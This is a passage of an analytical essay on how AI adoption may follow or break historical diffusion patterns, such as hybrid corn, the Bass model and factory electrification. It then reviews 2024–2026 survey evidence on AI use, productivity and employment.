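The statistical study of diffusion began with maize. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches followed the share of American corn land on which farmers planted hybrid seed, which gave higher yields than older varieties. In each state the share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a limit. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the general formula for this S-shaped or "logistic" curve:

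Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y is the share of adopters at time t, K is the final share, b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when Y is half of K. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/b years, so in Iowa, where b was about 1, it took farmers a little over four years.

Griliches used economics to explain why the curves differed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's soil and growing season, and seed companies started where they expected the largest sales. Farmers in Alabama began planting hybrids years after those in Iowa, largely because suitable seed wasn't available to them earlier. Once they could buy it, farmers switched faster where the gain per acre was larger. AI developers also choose which trades to build products for, and they too have started with a large and profitable one, computer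 programming.

A logistic curve describes the pattern without saying what makes people adopt. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a mechanism in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

f/(1−F) = p + qF

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and f is the rate at which F is growing. The left side is a hazard rate, roughly the probability that someone who has not yet adopted will do so this year. It has a constant part, p, for people who adopt on their own or because of advertising, and a part that grows with F, because people copy earlier adopters.

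Marketing researchers have found averages of about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 across many products. With these values, about 3% of eventual adopters buy in the first year on their own initiative. By the time half have adopted, each remaining person's yearly chance has risen to 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22%. Solving the equation gives

F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p) × e^−(p+q)t)

Half of eventual adopters have bought the product after about 6.5 years, and 90% after about 12.

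The trouble for forecasters is that very different futures can look the same at the start. The table compares a product that everyone will eventually use with one that only half of people ever will:

| Years after launch | Share using it if everyone eventually adopts (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | Share using it if half eventually adopt (p = 0.06, q = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
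| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 81% | 48% |

No survey could distinguish the two products in the first three years, since sampling error alone would exceed the difference. Early estimates of the final number of adopters also tend to be too low. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that when researchers fit the Bass model to short records, this estimate tends to be close to the number who have already adopted, so early fits often predict that growth is about to stop.

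If a product gets cheaper and better while it spreads, sales accelerate, which inflates the model's estimate of imitation. AI systems change so much from year to year that p, q and the final share are all likely to shift while researchers are measuring them.

The logistic curve and the Bass model also treat adoption as a yes-or-no event, so a law firm where one partner dictates letters to a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its practice around AI. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow logistic curves when the measure includes how intensively people use them.

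### How factories adopted electricity

The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, is AI forecasters' favourite example of how general-purpose technologies spread, largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short article by the economic historian Paul David (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo.

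Thomas Edison opened the first commercial central power station in the United States in 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, and a factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. David estimates that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

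The layout of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a single engine turning steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of their place in the sequence of work.

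Owners of the first electrified factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept nearly everything else, including the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some manufacturers changed to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own short shaft, turned by a smaller motor. They could then switch off one department while another worked late.

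"Unit drive", with a motor on every machine, made the shafts unnecessary. Engineers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them, and move one machine without stopping the others. Overhead cranes could travel where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy equipment, so builders could use lighter structures, and many new factories had only one storey.

Devine's figures, together with an estimate of the 1919 electric share from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show how late the benefit came:

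| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. Over the next ten years it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the First World War and by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

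Energy savings cannot explain a jump of that size. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest saving would have lowered total costs by less than 1%. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often let them produce 20 to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers may have been keener to report successes than failures, but even allowing for that, coal savings were a very small part of electricity's value to a factory owner.

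Crocker gave his summary two decades before the productivity surge, so well-informed engineers knew about the benefits long before most factories saw them. David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old buildings and equipment that still worked. Few owners could profitably abandon a sound mill to build a better one. Unit drive was also expensive to install because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

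Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced factories' own generators. Prices also fell because utilities escaped control by town governments and could build regional networks. In the 1920s, an investment boom gave firms the chance to build new plants designed for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Some firms never made the change. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn old-fashioned shafts.

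Electricity was only part of the cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. David and Wright argue that high wages and electrification reinforced each other. They find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. That pattern fits a cause that affected all of manufacturing, but high wages and electricity both did, so it can't separate their effects.

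The forty-year delay may therefore be partly due to the timing of the war and the immigration laws. It also describes manufacturing better than the whole economy. TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing during the 1920s but by only 14% on farms, many of which still had no electricity.

### Arrival is faster than deep use

Electricity in American factories is a single case. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the average is a poor guide to any one case. Their 2008 draft, which had a slightly higher average, gave a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18%.

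Newer technologies have reached countries sooner than older ones did. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration ran throughout the two centuries they studied, so it began long before computers or modern globalisation. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and estimated that the average lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

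Some of that fall may not be real. A technology invented in 2005 cannot yet have a recorded lag of fifty years, and researchers are unlikely to include a recent invention in their data if it has hardly spread. But these problems can't explain an acceleration that was already visible in the nineteenth century.

An adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, which may be long before most people use it. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* shows the difference by plotting landline telephone calls relative to the size of the economy in countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The curves have roughly the same shape, but some are further to the right because telephones arrived later, and some are lower because people made fewer calls even after telephones arrived.

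In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) measured how soon 25 technologies arrived in different countries and how much each country used them. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but the gap in use has widened. In their model, these two trends account for most of the change in the world distribution of income over two hundred years. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use adopted technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and see early signs that this gap is narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

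This evidence can support forecasts that AI will spread quickly and forecasts that it will spread slowly. The shorter lags suggest that AI will be available almost everywhere soon after its invention, and a chatbot on a website can be available that widely on the day of its release. But most of the forty years that electrification took came after the first factory had installed its motor. Evidence that technologies arrive sooner doesn't show that organisations now reorganise around them any faster.

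### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit while firms reorganise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign jobs, retrain people and organise its data. The results stay valuable for years, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output.

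Suppose that a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth 100 a year. For two years it moves ten of them to redesigning the business around AI, and their work is worth as much as the goods they would have made. From the third year all 100 workers use the new methods, and the firm sells goods worth 115:

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold per year | 100 | 90 | 115 |
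| Value of new methods created per year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Corrected output per worker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps, so its graph looks a little like the letter J. The firm never became less productive in the first two years, because its workers were also creating methods worth 20 in total. The later figure of 1.15 overstates productivity, because the firm is now using up an asset that statisticians never recorded. If wear and a normal return on that asset come to 4 a year, only 11 of the extra 15 represents greater efficiency.

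Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to the United States. After correcting for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software, they found that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity has not risen yet. But it can also be used to excuse a useless technology, since a firm that spends heavily on one also has high costs and poor results in the first years. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the hidden investment separately. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer its value from the stock market, assuming that investors pay more for a firm with valuable methods than its visible assets would justify.

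That assumption is risky during a boom. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, conclude that AI is a real technological revolution but that prices for some kinds of AI company look like a bubble. If investors are overpaying for AI, the stock-market method would count part of the overpayment as hidden investment, and the corrected productivity figures would be too high.

### Diffusion and national power

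If most of the value of a technology comes from reorganising work around it, the country that invents it may not gain the most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He contrasts it with a common theory that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

Ding compares the two theories in three industrial revolutions. He thinks the spread of iron machinery across many trades contributed more to Britain's early lead than its dominance in cotton textiles, which is often given as the cause. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of the science behind the new chemical industry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. By the 1980s Japan was ahead in important products such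 as memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States, which put computers to wider use.

In Ding's account, how widely a technology spreads depends on the supply of ordinary skills. A country needs many engineers who can adapt the technology to a brewery or a railway, even if they couldn't have invented it. Ding therefore emphasises technical colleges, common standards and links between universities and industry. For AI, this implies that governments should care at least as much about how many firms can use a good model as about which company trains the best one.

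Three revolutions are weak evidence for a theory of great powers, because the countries differed in many other ways. The United States had a huge internal market and abundant natural resources. Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s that would have hurt it no matter how widely it used computers. Causation may also run the other way, since a rich country can afford to install new technology in more places.

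Ding's argument also assumes that rivals have time to copy an invention while the inventor is still learning to use it. Rivals had that time with the machine tool, but in a sudden takeover the leading developer would win before ordinary firms on either side had changed much. None of Ding's cases involves such a takeover, so they don't show whether one could happen.

### Reasons for AI to spread faster

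*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's rapid early adoption partly to the fact that it runs on existing digital equipment and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity took more than thirty years to reach American farms after cities had it. Personal computers took about twenty years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. According to the report, AI took two years to reach a level of use that the internet reached in about five.

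Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, which also favors AI in a less obvious way. Early internet users often had to buy a computer and a modem, whereas the first people to use ChatGPT already owned everything they needed. AI has therefore spread quickly partly because others had already spent decades building the network.

A more unusual argument, which Alexander also makes, is that AI can help to install itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that firms have always relied on skilled workers to find out how to use a new technology, and that AI might now do this work. A capable AI system could do much of the work of reorganizing an office around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. It would also ease the shortage of skilled people that Ding thinks holds countries back.

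Such help would raise p and q in Bass's equation while the technology was spreading. If it doubled both, half of eventual adopters would have the product after 3.3 years instead of 6.5, and 90% would have it after about 6 years instead of 12. This is the best reason to think AI might break the historical pattern, because it applies to redesign, the slowest part of earlier transitions.

The gain depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose an insurance company needs five years to reorganise its claims department. It spends two on software and data, one on retraining, and two on agreements with regulators, hospitals and a union. An AI that did the software and data work instantly would shorten the project to three years. The remaining three years would shrink only if people also learned, negotiated and gave permission faster.

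### Reasons for delay

Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface need to give it the right context for complex work. They suggest that some firms may have to pay for new data systems and reorganise first. Old software and scattered records would then delay AI much as old mills delayed electricity. A cheaper model may not help much. The tasks that businesses gave Claude most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, which suggests that businesses cared more about what the model could do than about its price. But this evidence comes only from firms that had already decided to buy.

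Rapid progress can give firms a reason to delay adopting AI. Suppose reorganising a department costs 100 and saves 30 a year if designed for this year's AI, or 45 a year if designed for next year's better AI. Over five years, the firm gains 50 if it starts now (5 × 30 − 100) and 80 if it waits a year (4 × 45 − 100). But if it can put next year's model into the department it has already reorganised, starting now is best, with a gain of 110 (30 + 4 × 45 − 100). Software is easier to replace than a factory, so AI should cause less of this delay than heavy machinery did, provided new models fit into the old workflow.

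Legal liability could slow the spread of AI, although it didn't slow the spread of the electric motor. Electric drive reduced the risk of fire in factories because builders no longer had to leave holes in the floors for belts, and many owners paid lower insurance premiums. A hospital that lets AI choose a treatment may take on a new risk, since nobody knows how courts will divide the blame for a mistake. The hospital can reduce that risk by having a doctor check every decision, but it then loses much of the money it saves by using AI.

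Regulation can speed or slow the spread of a technology. Changes in the rules for American utilities helped bring cheap power to factories, and a clear law on who pays for AI's mistakes might encourage hospitals to use it. Requiring a licensed person to sign each document would slow adoption, however good the AI became.

New firms can avoid many of these delays. Some of the earliest factories to use group drive were newly built near Niagara Falls and had no earlier investment in shafts to protect. An accounting firm founded today can design every job around AI. How quickly such firms change an industry depends on how easily they can take customers from older ones, which is fairly easy in translation or web design and very hard in hospital care or electricity supply. AI will therefore probably transform some sectors decades before others, even if its abilities improve equally in all of them.

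### How much the past cases can support

Steam, electricity and computing all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Suppose we treat them as independent examples and start with no idea how often general-purpose technologies are this slow. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, that the next one will also be slow. Even this generous reading of history leaves a 20% chance that AI will be an exception, before accounting for anything special about AI.

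The three cases aren't independent, either. Computers run on electricity, and the first electric factories were slow to improve partly because they occupied existing buildings designed for steam. Economists also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. David and Wright note that other scholars' lists range from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and they worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". A longer list gives a forecaster more cases, but some of them spread much faster than electricity did.

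Forecasters must also choose a date from which to measure AI's spread. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of all factory power. Counting 36 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2058. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 2048, and counting from the workshop that named the field in 1956 gives 1992. Forecasters can't tell from the history of electricity which starting date is right.

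The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite is weak evidence of how long adoption will take. Its median dates for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart, so respondents seem to expect long delays. But the median date for full automation had moved from 2164 to 2116 since the survey a year earlier, and the two questions differed in ways besides diffusion.

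The historical record is most useful as evidence about what causes delay. In the best-documented case, people bought the technology long before they reorganised around it, and most of the gain came after the reorganisation. Knowing the benefits wasn't enough to make them reorganise while old buildings were still usable and labour was cheap. A forecast that AI will transform a sector as soon as it can do the work ignores these obstacles and conflicts with this history.

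The history of electrification is not enough to support a forecast that AI will take forty years to spread. Engineers, managers and electricians did all the work of redesigning factories in the 1910s and 1920s, and the motors they installed could do none of that work. If AI can do a large share of the redesign, it could take far less time, though earlier technologies give no basis for estimating how much less.

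## Where AI has spread and what it has changed

Surveys of AI since 2022 measure how many people and firms use it, how much of their work they do with it, and how it has affected output and jobs. Most of these surveys count even occasional users, so they can report high use even when AI has almost no effect on the economy. Use has spread quickly so far, but few organisations have built AI deeply into their work, and the measured effects are small outside a few occupations.

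### How many people and firms use AI

The share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% by May 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures in Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026). That 12-point rise took 21 months, as long as it took to reach 33% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

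If every worker eventually adopts AI, the growth since 2024 fits a logistic curve with a growth rate b of about 0.29, and adoption would take 15 years to go from 10% to 90%. If only 70% ever adopt it, b is about 0.4, and going from 10% to 90% of that limit would take 11 years. Both rates are much slower than the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa. Two data points are too few to tell which limit is right.

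Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), who run the survey behind the St. Louis figures, compared how quickly people took up generative AI, the personal computer and the internet after each one's first mass-market product. As of late 2024, workers had adopted generative AI about as fast as the PC, and overall use, including use at home, had grown faster than it did for either the PC or the internet.

AI has since overtaken the PC's pace of adoption at work too. Alan Krueger found in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) that about 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the first mass-market PC, and 37% in 1989. AI use at work passed 37% within three years instead of eight. AI use outside work is higher still, at 54.8% of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial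 Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, 2026).

American firms report much lower use of AI than American workers do. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 10% said yes in October 2025, four points more than a year earlier. In November the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts now counts. The share was 17% in December, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.8% for late April. The jump from 10% to 17% probably comes mostly from the new question, so joining the two series would overstate growth. The rise of almost three points after December is more likely to be real growth.

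Sceptics had drawn encouragement from the Bureau's figures just before it changed its question. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by firms' employment, had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. It also reported a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 employees, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The decline did not continue, and on the new question use at large firms rose from about 30% in December to 35.3% in late March.

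For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. In the United States, 78% said their firms used AI, more than four times the Census figure for about the same time. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included image creation, machine learning and robotics, and a list reminds people of uses they might forget. They also didn't have to limit their answers to the previous two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

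*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with about 41% of workers in November. The gap exists partly because a firm with five employees counts as much in the Census figure as one with fifty thousand, and large firms use AI more. Workers also use AI on their own initiative. The Independent's *How Americans are using AI at work* describes a 70-year-old employee of the hardware chain Home Depot who consults a chatbot on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions.

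### Differences between sectors and countries

In professional, scientific and technical services, 69.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 52.4% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). In late March, 45% of firms in the information sector, which includes software companies, told the Census Bureau they were using AI, more than twice the national average.

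AI use differs much more between rich and poor countries than among rich ones. Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of British firms, 65% of German firms and 59% of Australian firms used AI. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use in August 2025 by its share of the working-age population. The result was 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so working-age Israelis used Claude about 35 times as much, on average, as working-age Nigerians. The ratio for AI as a whole may be smaller, since Nigerians may prefer other chatbots.

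Programming made up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. This fits a pattern in which programmers adopt AI before people in other occupations, although Claude's popularity with programmers may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

### How much work people do with AI

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. AI use did not exceed 70% for any single task.

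Many workers therefore don't use AI for tasks that others in the same occupation use it for. Differences in what AI can do don't explain this well, since most of these workers could open the same chatbot. Other researchers had tried to predict use with "exposure scores", which rate how well AI could do or help with the tasks in each occupation. Bick and colleagues tested several of these scores and found that they explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with more freedom to organise their own work tended to use it more than predicted.

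Experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn to use AI for something obviously helpful, and then find other uses. If so, users would keep applying AI to more tasks for years even if the models stopped improving. But early adopters may have had jobs or personalities that suited AI, in which case later adopters may never use it as much.

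Most people still spend little time with AI. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025, reported by The Independent, nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 12% used it daily. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Time spent is growing fast, with average use among British executives rising from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

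### How deeply companies have integrated it

Yu and colleagues looked for deeper use in the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Companies face legal penalties for making false statements in these reports, so they have less room to exaggerate than in a press release. A language model read the paragraphs that mentioned AI and scored each company from 1, for no evidence that it used AI, to 5, for AI that was central to its strategy and embedded across the business. The share of companies with the top score rose in every part of the economy:

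| Companies with AI deeply integrated | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| All other sectors | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| All companies | 3.1% | 11.4% |

About two thirds of the companies with the top score are technology companies. Many of them sell AI or the equipment it runs on, so they describe it as central to their business. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has had the top score every year since 2016. The rise from 1% to 5.7% in other sectors is therefore a better guide to how far ordinary large companies have reorganised around AI.

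Even that figure is uncertain, because the method scores companies on what they write. Netflix received the lowest score in all ten years, although it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Tyson Foods, a meat producer, dropped from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, which more likely reflects a change in its report than the removal of AI from its factories.

Usage records show that customers are delegating more to AI products. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use through Claude's programming interface involved handing over a task rather than working on it with the model, compared with about half of use in the chat product. The share of chat conversations in which people delegated a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in eight months.

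AI companies' chat records are much less reliable as evidence of which occupations use AI. Bick and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks made up only 22% of use in their survey, but between 46% and 61% in three companies' chat records. Software that classifies conversations can usually detect text editing, but not whether the person is a lawyer preparing a contract or a scientist writing up an experiment, so it puts too much work into generic categories such as editing.

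*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

### Effects on output

Studies of single tasks often find large gains. Customer-support staff at a software company resolved about 15% more problems an hour after getting an AI assistant, according to Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Such gains can shrink before they reach customers.

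MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law would explain the gap if planning, review and testing now take most of the time. The measures of activity may also exaggerate the gain, since an AI agent can make many small changes to a program without adding much to it.

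Workers estimate larger gains from AI than their employers see. In late 2024, respondents to Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours. More recent rounds of the survey imply that AI raised productivity by about 5%, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, and both rely on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

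People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a randomised experiment at METR, 16 programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Programming tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging time saved.

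Among the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, and the estimated average gain over three years was 0.29%. Executives could choose "no impact" or a small or large effect in either direction, and many would probably have chosen "no impact" if their firm had gained half a percent. If all 89% had gained that much without noticing, the true average would be about 0.7%, more than double the estimate but still well below what workers report.

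The two groups could both be right despite the remaining difference. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour improving it, starting something less urgent or going home. None of these necessarily increases sales. Managers would have to give people more work, or hire fewer of them, before the saved time appeared in the firm's accounts.

Evidence from whole industries is a little more encouraging. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), found that industries with higher AI use have recently had faster productivity growth, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software were adopting new technology and raising productivity long before chatbots existed.

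Yu and colleagues found no link between deeper AI use and revenue per employee, but profits followed a pattern like the J-curve. Compared with companies that reported no use of AI, those outside technology that had put AI into particular products or processes had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower, while those with deep integration had margins 12.6 points higher. However, the 12.6-point figure is based on only 19 companies, and a profitable company can more easily afford to reorganise.

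Executives expect the gains to grow. On average, they forecast that productivity will rise 1.4% over three years, with country averages ranging from 0.9% in Germany and Australia to 2.3% in the United States. Even the American forecast amounts to less than 0.8% a year. British executives raised their forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives' forecasts of sales and employment one year ahead are usually close to the actual results, but the effect of a new technology is much harder to forecast.

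### Effects on jobs

More than 90% of the executives had seen no effect on employment either. On average, though, they expect AI to reduce it by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, asked the same question, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives know more about their firms' plans than employees do, but neither group was asked about jobs at companies that don't exist yet.

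For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed especially useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to government earnings records and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. This is much stronger evidence than an opinion survey, but the data end in 2024, before AI agents became useful for long tasks.

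An average over existing workers could also leave out people who never got a job. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than from existing staff leaving. Young people looking for their first job would therefore feel the effect first.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find such a pattern in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. They adjust for changes that affect a whole firm, so if a bank halves its hiring of both programmers and receptionists, this does not count as an effect of AI. In 2025 they estimated a relative decline of 16% for the young workers in the most exposed jobs. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, the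 gap had grown to 19%.

A gap of 19% would arise if employment fell by 5% in exposed occupations and grew by 17% in the others, since 0.95 divided by 1.17 is 0.81. The gap therefore does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The update did not find widespread job losses across the workforce, as its title indicates.

Remote work is a competing explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also jobs that people can do from home. Managers may have learned after 2020 that beginners are hard to train over video calls, or that they can hire an experienced programmer abroad for the same money. Comparing workers within the same company can't remove this effect, because one company may employ both remote programmers and on-site receptionists.

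Employment in exposed jobs that must be done on site is a better test. The 2025 version of the study reported that the decline was not confined to jobs suited to remote work, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. The timing is less helpful because the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates were also rising sharply and many technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

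AI had a clearer effect on freelance work, where a client can stop buying a service without laying anyone off. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and increased demand for machine-learning programming by 24%. One trade can therefore lose a large share of its work while total employment barely changes.

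Job cuts announced by large companies are weaker evidence. According to Yu and colleagues, Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon 16,000, Dell 11,000, Block 4,000 and Meta more than 2,000. The companies attributed nearly all of these cuts to restructuring around AI. The cuts total about 63,000, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. A company that hired too many people also has a reason to blame AI, since investors may see AI-related cuts as a sign of efficiency. Yu and colleagues found no large contraction in the companies' headcounts so far.

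### What the three views predicted

People who see AI as a limited tool expected it to do little for most firms' productivity, and so far it has done little. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a small effect by 2026, and the *AI 2027* team agreed with them that most people would still be doing their jobs in 2029. Suppose the chance of finding almost no effect by now was 95% under the limited-tool view, 85% under the middle view and 80% under the takeover view. Someone who began by thinking the three views equally likely should now give them about 37%, 33% and 31%. The small effect so far, though it is the most widely reported finding about AI and the economy, therefore barely helps in choosing between them.

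The growth in use is slightly better evidence. Anyone who expected demand to stall in late 2025 was wrong, while both of the other views predicted more growth. Still, a critic such as Emily Bender could accept that 45% of workers use chatbots but reply that people often use products that do them little good. Answering her would require evidence that use becomes deeper and more valuable over time.

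There is some evidence that large companies outside technology and finance are integrating AI more deeply, though few have gone far, and that experienced workers use it for more tasks. Exposure scores suggest that AI could help clerical workers a lot, so their low use of it is especially hard to explain if AI's ability is the only obstacle. The middle view predicted this pattern most directly, because it holds that habits, skills and rules delay the use of abilities AI already has.

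McKinsey's survey provides the strongest current evidence for the limited-tool view. Many more large companies expanded their use of agents, but the share of companies that saw an effect on profit, 37%, did not rise. One year is too short to tell whether agents are failing to affect profit or the effect is taking the usual time to appear. If the share were still 37% in 2029, after agents had become common, proponents of the middle view would need a better explanation than old software and slow managers.

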